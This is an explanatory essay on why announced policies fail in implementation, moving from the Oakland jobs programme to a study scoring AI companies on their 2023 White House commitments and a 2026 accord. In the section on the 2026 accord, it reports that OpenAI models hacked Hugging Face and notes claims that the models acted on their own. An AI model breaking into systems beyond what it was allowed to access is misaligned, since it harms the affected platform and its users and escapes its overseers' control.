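# Why announced AI safety policies and voluntary commitments may fail in implementation

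## Why policies change on the way from announcement to practice

An AI safety policy is a law, official order or public promise meant to reduce the harm that artificial intelligence can do. Many are voluntary commitments, which are public promises, usually by companies, that carry no legal penalty in themselves if broken. Governments and companies have announced many laws, orders and promises about AI since 2023. After each announcement, somebody must write the detailed rules, find money, hire people who understand the subject, win the agreement of other bodies and check what those bodies did. Political scientists call this implementation, meaning everything that must happen between a decision or promise and its effect in practice. The implementation gap is the difference between a policy's promises and what people did to carry them out.

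The study of the gap between announced policy and practice is half a century older than the promises about AI. According to the textbook *Implementing Public Policy* (Hill and Hupe, 2002), it became a field of its own in the United States in the early 1970s, after many of the large social programmes of the 1960s War on Poverty and Great Society had achieved little. Until then, scholars had tended to assume that politicians gave clear instructions and administrators followed them. *Learning from the Literature on Policy Implementation* (Najam, 1995) describes a first generation of case studies, most of them about failure, and a second generation of attempts at general explanation. Those attempts had by then produced many models, but no theory that most scholars accepted or that could predict which policies would fail. The field does offer a good set of questions to ask about a policy, most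 of which go back to one jobs programme in California.

### The Oakland jobs programme

In 1965 the US Congress authorised subsidies for public works that would bring jobs to the long-term unemployed. The Economic Development Administration (EDA), an agency in the Department of Commerce, chose Oakland for a concentrated effort. In 1966 it had $23 million available for the city and announced 3,000 jobs. Under the plan, the EDA would pay the Port of Oakland, a local public body, to build an aircraft maintenance hangar. The Port would lease the hangar to a private airline, World Airways. The airline would hire local unemployed people, most of them from racial minorities, and a training programme would teach them the skills they needed. A delegation chain is a sequence like this, in which each body must act before a policy can take effect.

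*Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky 1984; first edition 1973) traces the decisions one by one. The EDA wanted the power to take its money back if World Airways' hiring fell short. The airline refused, and the contract included a hiring plan but not that power. In 1968 the Port estimated that the hangar would cost nearly $5 million more than planned and asked the EDA to pay the difference. The EDA used the request to press for firmer hiring promises, argued until early 1969 and then refused. Construction did not go forward in the meantime, and the airline told the EDA that it was replacing its hiring plan with one that promised fewer jobs for minorities.

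The training programme needed the agreement of World Airways, California's employment department, the EDA, and units in the federal departments of Labor and of Health, Education, and Welfare. After almost two years of review and negotiation, Health, Education, and Welfare vetoed the plan, and no training took place. The architects' contracts for the hangar came only in mid-1971, nearly six years after Congress had acted. By then the EDA had spent roughly $10 million and created perhaps 100 jobs, few of which went to the long-term unemployed.

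The Oakland case became famous largely because no one was clearly to blame. O'Toole (2011) points out in *The EDA in Oakland*, an essay on the influence of Pressman and Wildavsky's book, that Congress had appropriated the money, local people seemed to favour the project and there was little open conflict. Pressman and Wildavsky put the failure down to causes "of a prosaic and everyday character": participants had to give a series of approvals and then keep to what they had agreed. Miernyk (1977), in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*, also describes friction inside the agency. The EDA had sent a task force of young staff to speed things up in Oakland, but the Washington staff did not share their sense of urgency. The EDA also wanted the projects to be financially sound and to stimulate growth, and at the same time to employ people who mostly lacked the skills for the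 jobs.

### Seventy approvals

Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decision points in the programme, at which somebody had to agree before work could continue. Many of these points required agreement from several participants, which brought the total to 70 clearances. A clearance is one participant's approval, without which a policy cannot go on.

The multiplication that follows is simple. If each clearance succeeds with probability $p$, and if one participant's answer has no bearing on another's, then all $n$ of them succeed with probability $p^n$. With 70 clearances the results look like this:

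| Chance that any one clearance succeeds | Chance that all 70 succeed | Refusals to expect among 70 | Clearances needed to push the odds below even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.7 | 69 |
| 0.95 | 0.028 | 3.5 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 0.0006 | 7 | 7 |

If a policy needs approval from seventy participants, and each independently says yes 95 percent of the time, the chance that all of them approve is less than 3 percent. A policy can therefore fail without anyone opposing it, and an observer looking for the person who blocked it may find only people who agreed to nearly everything. Delays also accumulate. Even if nobody refuses, seventy approvals in sequence take about four years if each takes three weeks.

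The formula is too pessimistic, however, because it allows each clearance only one try and treats a refusal as final. In a 1982 reply summarised by Hill and Hupe, Bowen objected that officials and firms usually deal with each other more than once, and have other business together that gives them reasons to cooperate. Suppose that each try at a clearance has a 0.90 chance of success, independent of the others, and that the applicant may try three times. The chance of three refusals in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001, so the clearance succeeds with probability 0.999. The probability that seventy such clearances all succeed is 0.93, whereas failure was nearly certain with one try each.

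Bowen's other tactics reduce the number of separate clearances or make some approvals raise the odds of others. An organiser can bundle approvals, so that participants settle seven matters in one negotiation. If each of ten bundles has a 0.90 chance of approval, the chance that all ten pass is 0.35, or 0.90 if each bundle gets two tries. The organiser can also start a bandwagon by first winning over the people whose agreement will sway the rest. If the first ten clearances each have a 0.90 chance and their success lifts the other sixty to 0.999 each, the chance that all seventy succeed is 0.33, against 0.0006 without the bandwagon. Finally, the organiser can narrow the policy so that fewer people need to approve it.

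These tactics have drawbacks that the calculations leave out. Three tries raise the chance of agreement to 0.999 only if the tries are independent, and a department that rejects a training plan for a settled reason will reject it again next month. Repeated tries also take time, and a policy's deadline may pass before agreement is reached. Cutting the policy down has the most serious drawback, because it gains agreement by giving up part of the policy's content. When World Airways replaced its hiring plan with a weaker one, it made that part of the bargain easier to keep but removed some of the reason for building the hangar.

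The inputs are the weaker half of the model. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, tested the calculation and found no evidence for its range of probabilities. Nobody had measured how often a real clearance succeeds, and the result depends heavily on the figure the modeller chooses. Alexander also concluded that the model fits only one special case of implementation, and that successful implementation may require organisations to depend on one another, which the model treats purely as a hazard. O'Toole raises a related doubt about the book as a whole, which is that it told a gripping story about one project and fitted a theory to it afterwards.

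So the figure of 0.028 is not a forecast for any actual policy. The criticism leaves a more modest claim intact, which is that the number of participants matters because small doubts about each one multiply. Whoever announces a policy that depends on many participants should be able to say who will try again with those who refuse.

### From the top and from the front line

The Oakland programme looks like a failure when judged against Washington's goal of 3,000 jobs. Hill and Hupe use the term "top-down" for accounts that start from an official decision and compare later events with it. The British writers Brian Hogwood and Lewis Gunn drew up the best-known checklist of this kind. In Hill and Hupe's summary, policymakers should ensure, among other things, that a policy has enough time and resources, that it rests on a valid theory of cause and effect, that there are few links between cause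 and effect, that one agency can do the work without depending on others, that everyone understands and shares the objectives, and that those in charge can obtain perfect obedience. Hogwood and Gunn knew that no government ever meets all the conditions, and they offered the list as a way to identify which ones are missing. The Oakland programme lacked nearly all of them.

Another American, Eugene Bardach, made the top-down view more practical. He saw implementation as a set of games in which the players pursue their own ends, and held that a policy needs a "fixer" who stays with it after the vote. His model was Frank Lanterman, a California politician who spent the last part of a long career on mental health reform. After the law passed, Lanterman dealt with obstacles day by day, influenced appointments and sought further legislation when the first law fell short. He supplied persistence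 in Bowen's sense, and many announced policies have no one who does this.

Bottom-up accounts start with the people who deal with the public. Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers, lower courts and legal aid offices. Workers in these jobs have wide discretion over individual cases, but far too many cases to give each one the attention it should get. They cope by developing routines. Police officers, for example, learn to recognise types of situation instead of weighing each one. Lipsky argues that these routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". Critics had argued, for instance, that the way welfare offices operated kept down the number of people who sought help, although workers did not generally tell anyone not to apply. Lipsky says that what workers do all day explains such a result better than the statute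 does.

In Lipsky's account, front-line staff mostly want to serve and are doing what they can with the time they have. Tighter control from above adds to the pressure that led them to adopt routines, so it tends to make their work more routine and leave less attention for the person they are serving. Hill and Hupe think readers miss the point when, as often happens, they take Lipsky to have shown that such staff are hard to control.

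The two schools also disagree about what counts as success, and they have never fully resolved this. Susan Barrett and Colin Fudge, writing from the bottom-up side in 1981, argued that if implementation means getting something done, then a compromise along the way is a means of doing it, not a failure. Hill and Hupe objected that without somebody's goals as a standard, no one can tell a compromise that achieved something from one that abandoned the objective. Hogwood and Gunn, discussing Barrett and Fudge's position in 1984, defended the top-down view on the ground that voters elect the people who make policy. Wildavsky moved some way towards the bottom-up view in a chapter he wrote with Giandomenico Majone for a later edition of *Implementation*, which treated policy and practice as shaping each other over time.

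It seems fair to judge an announced commitment first by the top-down standard, which is whether practice matches the promise, because the government or company chose its own words. The bottom-up method is better for explaining the result. In Richard Elmore's version, "backward mapping," the analyst starts with the individual choice that a policy is meant to change, identifies the rules and pressures closest to that choice, and only then works back up to the people who announced the policy. For a promise to test AI models before release, the analyst would start with the meeting where someone decides whether a model is ready.

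### Vague policies and disputed ones

Matland (1995) proposed that top-down and bottom-up writers had been studying different kinds of policy, which differ in ambiguity and conflict. Ambiguity is how unclear a policy's goals or methods are. Conflict is the degree to which the people involved want incompatible things. Each can be high or low, which gives four types of implementation. The examples below are invented.

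| Type | Ambiguity | Conflict | What mostly decides the result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Low | Low | Whether the resources are there | A town moves rubbish collection from Tuesday to Thursday |
| Political | Low | High | Who has the power to impose or block it | A city bans parking on a shopping street and the shopkeepers object |
| Experimental | High | Low | Who takes part, and local conditions | A school board tells every school to improve its pupils' wellbeing |
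| Symbolic | High | High | Which local coalition is stronger | A divided council rules that new buildings must respect the character of the town |

Each type needs a different remedy. The rubbish collection needs lorries and a leaflet, and a checklist like Hogwood and Gunn's works well for it. The parking ban needs wardens and a mayor who will not give way. More money would do little for the wellbeing order until some schools had tried something and compared results, and Lipsky's kind of observation is the natural way to find out what they did. What the council's ruling on character means in practice will depend on whether builders or the residents' association have more power in the district.

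Ambiguity also affects how well an outsider can check whether a policy has been carried out. Anyone can see whether cars still park on the shopping street, but nobody can say with confidence whether a school has improved wellbeing, because the order never defined what would count. Vague wording helps at the announcement because people who disagree can sign the same text. They have to face their disagreement later, when somebody must decide what the text requires and the media have moved on.

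### Money, skill and willingness

Capacity is the staff, skill, money, legal powers and access to information that a body needs to carry out a task. It is one of five factors that Najam draws from the literature. The others are the content of the policy, the institutional setting that the policy must pass through, the commitment of those who carry it out, and the support or resistance of the groups that it helps or hurts. Hogwood and Gunn add that a policy may stall even when total resources are sufficient, because each stage needs its own combination of resources at the right time. For example, an agency needs both money for salaries and the power to demand documents to carry out an inspection.

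An unfunded mandate is a duty imposed on a body without the money to perform it. Suppose a state orders every town to inspect all rented flats once a year but sends no funds. A town with 6,000 such flats has two inspectors, who can each visit four flats a day. Over 220 working days they can visit 1,760, so a flat can expect a visit about every three and a half years. In practice, the policy depends on how the inspectors choose which flats to visit. They may go where tenants complain, which favours tenants who know how to complain, or they may choose new buildings near the office because those are quick to inspect. This connects Lipsky's argument to the problem of capacity, since the lack of funds leads inspectors to adopt rules of thumb that nobody voted on.

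People who have the means to carry out a policy may still be unwilling to do so. *The Policy Implementation Process* (Van Meter and Van Horn, 1975) draws on the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who distinguished three ways an organisation can get people to comply. It can punish them, pay them, or appeal to their values and standing through praise and disapproval. Etzioni argued that appeals to values work on people who already believe in the goal, payment works on those weighing costs and benefits, and hostile people require the threat of punishment. A voluntary commitment by definition carries no legal penalty of its own, so it relies on belief, reputation and whatever the company stands to gain in business. These may be enough if belief in the goal is strong, but they provide little support when the promise starts to cost money and a rival has made no such promise.

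### Compliance on paper

Some policies lack money and powers because their makers never intended much to change. These symbolic policies signal concern but are not designed or resourced to alter behaviour. This sense of "symbolic" overlaps with Matland's symbolic type but is not identical to it, because a policy can be clear and popular and still be a gesture. Intentions are hard to prove, so a policy's design is better evidence. A policy that assigns no responsibility, sets no deadline, provides no budget and requires no reporting lacks most of what would make it work, whatever its makers intended.

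Decoupling happens further down the chain, when an organisation that receives or adopts a policy keeps it on paper but carries on as before. For example, a hospital may post a hand-washing protocol on every wall while its doctors are too rushed to follow it. This can happen without anyone lying, because the people who write the protocol may face different problems from those who work on the ward. An inspector who only asks to see the protocol won't find out whether doctors follow it.

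*Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) explains how compliance on paper can become the legal standard in American civil rights law, with courts taking their idea of compliance from the firms that the law was meant to govern. Virtually all American companies now have policies against discrimination, yet women and minorities remain underrepresented, most of all in senior jobs, and tend to earn less. Edelman attributes part of this gap to the way the law is put into practice. The law forbids discrimination in broad terms but leaves open what an employer must do, so managers respond with what they know how to make, such as written policies, personnel manuals, complaint offices and training courses. These spread from firm to firm until they look like the normal meaning of the law. When an employee sues, the lawyers on both sides argue about whether the firm had the proper procedures, and the judge infers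 fair treatment from the manual and the course without asking whether either one reduces discrimination.

The theory is persuasive about the mechanism but less conclusive about the size of its effect. Gaps in pay and promotion have several causes, so their persistence does not by itself show that the procedures had no effect. Settling the question would require comparing the same workplaces with and without the policies, which is impossible. Edelman's publisher acknowledges in its summary of the book that the policies represent some progress. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an article in a symposium on the book, examines when symbolic structures might be effective and whether legal reform could limit the process Edelman describes. Those questions remain open, but such structures could help in some cases. Someone employed in a complaints office set up for show may still take the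 job seriously, and a written policy gives employees something to quote.

Even so, Edelman's account changes what an investigator should look for. In the Oakland story, the policy visibly stalls for lack of agreement, and a journalist can photograph the empty lot. In Edelman's sequence, every document is in order and every official is satisfied. An investigator can find the gap between the documents and the firm's practice only by examining the practice, and the firm controls access to it.

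### Three questions about results

The mayor of Oakland, John Reading, disputed that the programme had failed. After the *New York Times* reviewed *Implementation* favourably, he wrote to the newspaper that the Port had reported more than 5,000 jobs from a new marine terminal and an industrial park, about 40 per cent of them held by minorities. Miernyk looked into the dispute but could not resolve it, because the official employment figures covered a five-county labour market, far too large an area to show what had happened in one part of Oakland. Unemployment across the five counties had risen from 5.0 per cent in 1965 to 5.7 per cent in 1972, which is very weak evidence for either side.

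The quarrel arose partly because people used one name for different things. An output is what a policy produces, such as a building, a report or a set of rules. An outcome is the change the policy was meant to bring, in this case less long-term unemployment. The terminal was an output. Jobs there were a step closer to the goal, but a job in Oakland did not necessarily go to an Oakland resident, let alone an unemployed one. According to Miernyk's figures, the connection between the city's jobs and its residents had loosened, with 69 per cent of employed Oakland residents working in the city in 1960 and only 51 per cent by 1970.

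Outputs are easier to count and photograph than outcomes, so agencies tend to report them. By the end of 1972 the EDA had taken part in 2,750 public works projects nationwide. Miernyk sorted the spending, about $861 million, by its connection to economic activity. Seven per cent went to projects directly linked to a particular business, and 14 per cent to projects with an indirect link. The other 79 per cent paid for amenities, many of them water and sewer systems, that communities needed but that might not create any jobs. Nobody had misused the money, and the EDA had helped build an impressive number of things, but most of the spending offered only a hope of economic development.

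Good delivery does not guarantee good results either. Van Meter and Van Horn distinguish performance, the degree to which a policy's intended services reach people, from impact, the effect of those services on the problem. A policy must be delivered to succeed, but a government can deliver a programme exactly as planned and leave the problem unchanged, because the idea behind the programme was wrong or because circumstances changed. An investigator who finds no improvement should therefore consider both the execution and the idea, and should not blame the execution merely because it is easier to see.

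Additionality is the part of a result that would not have happened without the policy. Miernyk describes how it can be missing even from honest accounts. A town asks the EDA to pay for a larger water supply, and offers as evidence that a firm has already agreed to open a plant there once the water is available. If the EDA moves quickly, it can take credit for "creating" the jobs. It may have created them, but the town might have borrowed the money elsewhere, or the firm might have built the same plant in another town and hired the same number of people. The existence of the plant and its jobs therefore doesn't show what the grant added. Mayor Reading's 5,000 jobs raise the same doubt, because the letter did not include the number that would have come to the port without federal help.

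A commitment's output, its outcome and the difference it made have to be judged separately, because success at one is little evidence of success at the others. Suppose a company promises to test its products for safety and publishes a test report. The report is the output, and safer customers would be the outcome. If the company had already been running the same tests for years, the promise added only the publication, however good the outcome. This last problem is especially likely with voluntary commitments, since companies find it easiest to promise what they already do or plan to do.

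### Four ways to fail

These ideas help distinguish the ways a policy can fail. The simplest is that nobody carries it out. The deadline passes, and the promised report, office or training course does not exist. Pressman and Wildavsky applied the word "implementation" only to policies that had begun, with the law passed and the money committed, so that a failure of implementation meant an inability to follow through. The training programme in Oakland failed in this way. Such failures are fairly easy to establish because the promised thing is missing, though it may only be late. A six-month delay is ordinary when a policy requires seventy steps, but if nobody is responsible for the work and no new date is set, the work is unlikely to be done.

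People may also carry out a policy only on paper, producing the required output while daily work goes on as before. Edelman's manuals are an example if their critics are right, and so is a hiring plan written into a contract with no means of enforcement. Public documents cannot establish this failure because they are in order. Establishing it takes an audit, a leak, a court case or a former employee's account, and without one of these, nobody outside the organization knows whether daily work has changed.

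A policy can also change what people do without reducing the harm it was meant to address. Inspectors visit and the company runs the tests, but the harm continues at the same rate or falls no more than it would have anyway. Either the policy was based on a mistaken idea of what would prevent the harm, or it targeted behaviour that was already improving. The people who carried out the policy are least to blame for this kind of failure. It is also the hardest kind to prove, because doing so requires estimating what would have happened without the policy.

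Finally, a new government may repeal an order, or a company may replace a firm promise with a softer one. Either change is a failure by the standard of the original announcement, but Wildavsky and Majone would have expected good policies to change as people learned from using them. Whether a change was learning or retreat depends on its timing and direction. Policymakers who revise a rule after a trial, and give reasons that refer to the trial, have probably learned something from it. World Airways replaced its hiring plan before it had hired anyone under it, so it had no hiring results to learn from.

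## The White House commitments of 2023 and 2026

The Oakland jobs programme stalled because dozens of participants had to agree before anyone could build or train anything. In July 2023 seven companies made the first big set of AI safety promises, telling the White House how they would handle the risks of their own products. These promises had hardly any delegation chain, because the companies could keep most of them without anyone else's agreement. But nobody was responsible for checking whether they did, and the first thorough attempt to find out came two years later.

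### Eight promises and a change of scope

The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. All sixteen made the same eight commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later broke each commitment into yes-or-no tests, called indicators. The last column gives the number of indicators for each.

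| Commitment | What the companies promised | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Have staff and outsiders attack a model to find dangers, such as help with biological weapons or hacking | 3 |
| 2. Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about risks and about attempts to get round safeguards | 4 |
| 3. Security of model weights | Protect unreleased weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from outsiders and from disloyal staff | 3 |
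| 4. Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find flaws | 2 |
| 5. Provenance | Mark AI-made sound and images so that people can recognise them | 4 |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish what a model can and cannot do, its proper uses and its safety tests | 7 |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Strengthen safety teams and research, advance privacy, protect children | 4 |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and teach people about AI | 3 |

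The July commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", according to the text reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*. This meant models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model then released. In September the White House changed the threshold to the most advanced model of the company making the commitment.

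The difference matters most for companies behind the leaders. Suppose the best model on the market scores 80 on some scale of ability, and a smaller firm whose best model scores 50 releases one that scores 60. The September wording covers the new model, but the July wording does not. Under the July wording, a company could have signed and never had to red-team a model, as long as it stayed behind OpenAI. Both versions leave out a cheap model that is weaker than the firm's best one, even if far more people use it.

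The companies meant the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. President Biden issued an executive order on AI in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded it in 2025, but the companies' commitments stayed in place.

### From a vague promise to a score

Wang and colleagues took the wording of their 30 indicators from the commitments and scored all 16 companies on each one, for a total of 480 scores. A company got a point if it had published enough evidence by 31 December 2024 to show that it had done what the indicator described. The researchers searched for this evidence by hand and with an AI search engine. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses, so each company controlled the evidence used to score it.

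Commitment seven shows how much interpretation this took. The companies committed "generally" to giving their trust and safety teams more power, furthering research on AI safety, "advancing privacy", protecting children and managing the risks of AI in advance. The text defines none of these terms. Wang and colleagues turned each of the first four promises into a question, but wrote no separate question for the general promise to manage risks. They then had to decide what counted as a yes. For the question about trust and safety teams, a company had to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection earned the point because they had made the teams' assessments part of the steps before a launch and had authorised the teams to use a full range of tools against malicious users. No other company earned it, including OpenAI, which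 had the highest total score. The point was worth a quarter of the score for commitment seven and a thirtieth of the total.

The question about children was harder to settle because it covered measures as different as moderating AI-made abuse images and monitoring how young children use a chatbot. Meta got its point for working with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two American organisations that fight child abuse. Meta's platforms also use end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. Wang and colleagues knew this but awarded the point because they had decided to credit any constructive step, even by a company whose other conduct contradicted it. They also questioned whether commitments this broad mean anything.

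Two of the researchers used the same documents to judge separately whether companies had kept their commitments. They agreed on 363 of the 480 cases, or 76 per cent, but random scoring would have produced agreement on about half. The whole team then discussed the other 117 cases to settle them. They attributed much of the disagreement to the wording of the commitments and to how unevenly companies document their work. The disagreement is a practical example of Matland's ambiguity.

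### How the companies scored

| Company | Signed | Indicators met (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83.3 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80.0 |
| Google | July 2023 | 76.7 |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73.3 |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 66.7 each |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53.3 |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 50.0 each |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43.4 |
| Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | September 2023 | 36.7 each |
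| Adobe | September 2023 | 36.7 (see below) |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 36.7 |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13.3 |

Wang and colleagues report a mean score of 53.3 per cent, but the scores in their text average 52.5. The most likely reason is an error in Adobe's score, since all their averages are correct if Adobe scored 50.0. Apple scored low, but it had signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off.

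The six highest-scoring companies are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a trade association that four of them founded in the same month as the first commitments. Its members average 74.4 per cent, and the other ten companies average 40.7 per cent. The Forum has published guidance meant partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments, but it is not an inspectorate like the one the nuclear industry set up for itself. The commitments also fit its members' ordinary business well. Wang and colleagues suspect that a similar fit explains why the July 2023 signatories scored higher than the September group (69.0 against 44.6 per cent). The gap between Forum members and the other companies is therefore poor evidence that the Forum made any company behave better.

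Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, which matters because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9 per cent, which cannot be right because, with eleven zeros and no full marks, the average cannot exceed 20.8.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme to detect threats from its own staff. In comments published days after the first signing, Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned that, especially in security, doing something on paper is very different from doing it well enough to reduce the main risks (CNAS 2023).

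Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, did little better, with an average score of 34.4 per cent and eight scores of zero. A company may have good reason to keep its defences against theft secret, but a bounty works only if people know about it. Some of the existing bounties also covered little. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a check one year after the first signing, reported that OpenAI's programme excluded problems with its models. The programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks the companies' safety work, told the outlet that the wording was so loose that a bounty with such gaps "arguably complies with the commitment". He thought that most companies were technically keeping most commitments,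 often weakly.

Companies earned some of the easiest points for things they had other reasons to do. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which they also do to sell the models. All sixteen belonged to a forum for sharing information, because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. No company satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

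### What the scores leave out

A zero in the study means that the researchers found insufficient public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. Only the sixth commitment was a promise to publish. A company may have protected its model weights well without saying so, and Wang and colleagues concede that full openness about security could weaken it. They answer that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more. An earlier investigation found a similar pattern. For the first anniversary of the commitments, *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six answered. Wang and colleagues summarise the results as showing evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and spending on safety research, but less progress on information sharing, third-party reporting and public reporting.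 Both checks relied on what the companies chose to disclose.

The scores cannot show whether the pledges changed what companies did, either. The researchers' automated search covered each company's actions "since the beginning of 2023", more than six months before anyone signed. A company could therefore earn points for work it had finished before making the pledge. In March 2023, for example, OpenAI described using outside experts to red-team GPT-4. Wang and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest that, six months after a pledge, companies report what they did about each commitment, partly so that readers can tell whether the pledge made a difference.

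Some commitments did not suit the companies that made them. Half the signatories had no models that produce sound or images, and the study gave them credit for marking such material because they had nothing to mark. Full credit on that commitment is worth 13.3 percentage points of the total, equal to Apple's entire score. On weight security, by contrast, a company that trains few or no models has little to guard but still scores zero if it publishes nothing. The totals in the middle of the table, where many of these companies sit, are therefore a poor guide to which companies were more careful. The totals also depend on how long the text of each commitment was. Public reporting yielded seven indicators and weight security three, so publishing documents counts for more than twice as much as protecting a model from theft.

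### The accord of September 2026

The companies returned to the White House in 2026 after OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the hack, one of a run of AI security incidents that year, set off a new push for safety measures. On 29 September 2026, the day of the meeting, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had ignored staff concerns about security months before the hack. Company emails seen by the newspaper showed executives calling for faster testing, which went ahead without proper security checks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said around the same time that the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Plaintiffs in a California class action over the hack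 argue that OpenAI broke the state's law against computer intrusion and cannot defend itself by saying the models acted on their own.

OpenAI had ranked first on the 2023 scoreboard, based on evidence that ended 21 months earlier. One of the five indicators it missed was whether the company gives its trust and safety teams real resources or authority. The staff who raised the alarm may not have been on those teams, so the connection to that indicator is suggestive at most. But the *Times* report describes a company in which people saw a danger and could not get anyone to act on it, and published test results would not have revealed that.

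Duball calls the document that came out of the meeting the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, while Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026) that "super intelligence" is simply the president's preferred term for AI. Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that the document is one page long. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, and all but xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, both among the six highest scorers in the study, are not among the signatories.

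The accord has four points, and they deal with a company's internal controls and with outside checks on them. The signatories undertake to:

- adopt "robust internal controls" that monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended;
- give the staff who oversee models enough power to keep the models from hacking or improperly entering technical systems;
- bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work;
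- have an independent committee of the board review the findings and the company's response.

Compared with the eight commitments of 2023 this is a narrow list, and the part about hacking answers the Hugging Face incident directly.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. In Etzioni's terms, the government was relying on the companies' values and standing, without payment or punishment. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* quotes Trump comparing the document to a constitution and stressing that he had signed it "as president", but a president's signature does not turn a pledge into law. Asked about harmful uses of AI, Trump said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would deal with them. Duball points out that this list left out the Federal Trade Commission, the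 agency that can pursue a company for deceiving the public about its own conduct.

### The accord against the study's recommendations

Wang and colleagues ended with three recommendations for anyone drafting such commitments. A commitment should define precisely its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. It should target companies in a position to carry it out, and the public should be able to verify whether they have.

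The accord is more precise than commitment seven. Anyone with access to a company's board papers can tell whether it has an independent committee on AI risk, whereas nobody can say when a company has finished "advancing privacy". But the accord is still loose about audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could keep the promise by hiring the firm that helped design its controls, agreeing on a narrow list of things to examine and receiving a favourable report. A developer that gave a demanding outsider access to everything would also have kept it. Bug bounties raise the same problem. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but the objection does not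 depend on that interest.

The accord is better targeted because its signatories are few and mostly alike. Five of the six are best known in AI for the large models they build. The sixth, Nvidia, earns its money mainly from chips but signed the same text. The accord suits the companies that signed it, but it doesn't cover every large developer, since Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments most in verification, since nobody set up a mechanism to monitor the companies in 2023. In 2024 Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that "we're going to need external assessments with teeth". The accord provides for external assessments, but a company faces no consequences for ignoring the results. The assessor reports to a board committee, which doesn't let the public verify anything. Desai wants the reports to state what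 the assessor examined, left out and found, in a form that regulators and customers can use as well as boards. If the signatories also reported after six months, as Wang and colleagues advise, the first reports would be due at the end of March 2027.

By early December 2026 the accord was less than ten weeks old, so it was too early to call a company late for not having completed an outside audit. The government had already acted at the start of October, when Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, as Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The group is an output, and its existence is not evidence about any company's controls. On 6 November Desai still described assessor qualifications and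 conflict-of-interest rules as things the signatories had an opportunity to establish. Until they do, even a completed audit will be hard to interpret.

### The case for voluntary pledges

Companies can make a pledge much faster than a legislature can pass a law. The first seven signed within eight months of ChatGPT's release. In 2026 Congress was at an impasse over AI, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House task force report. Governments can also correct a pledge quickly. The White House took two months to rewrite a scope clause that would have excused most of the companies about to sign, while amending a statute usually takes far longer.

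Several people told Transformer that the 2023 commitments were a good first step because they let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules in use. Wang and colleagues add that companies can try different ways of meeting a voluntary commitment, with less need to design around legal risk, and that the same commitment can apply in countries with very different laws. Some evidence suggests that those who draft pledges have learned from experience. In Seoul in May 2024, companies made the more definite promise to publish safety frameworks. Wang and colleagues found that a set of White House commitments on sexual images, also from 2024, already followed some of their recommendations. The outside audits of 2026 are a further step. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard set by the industry itself, but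 holds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

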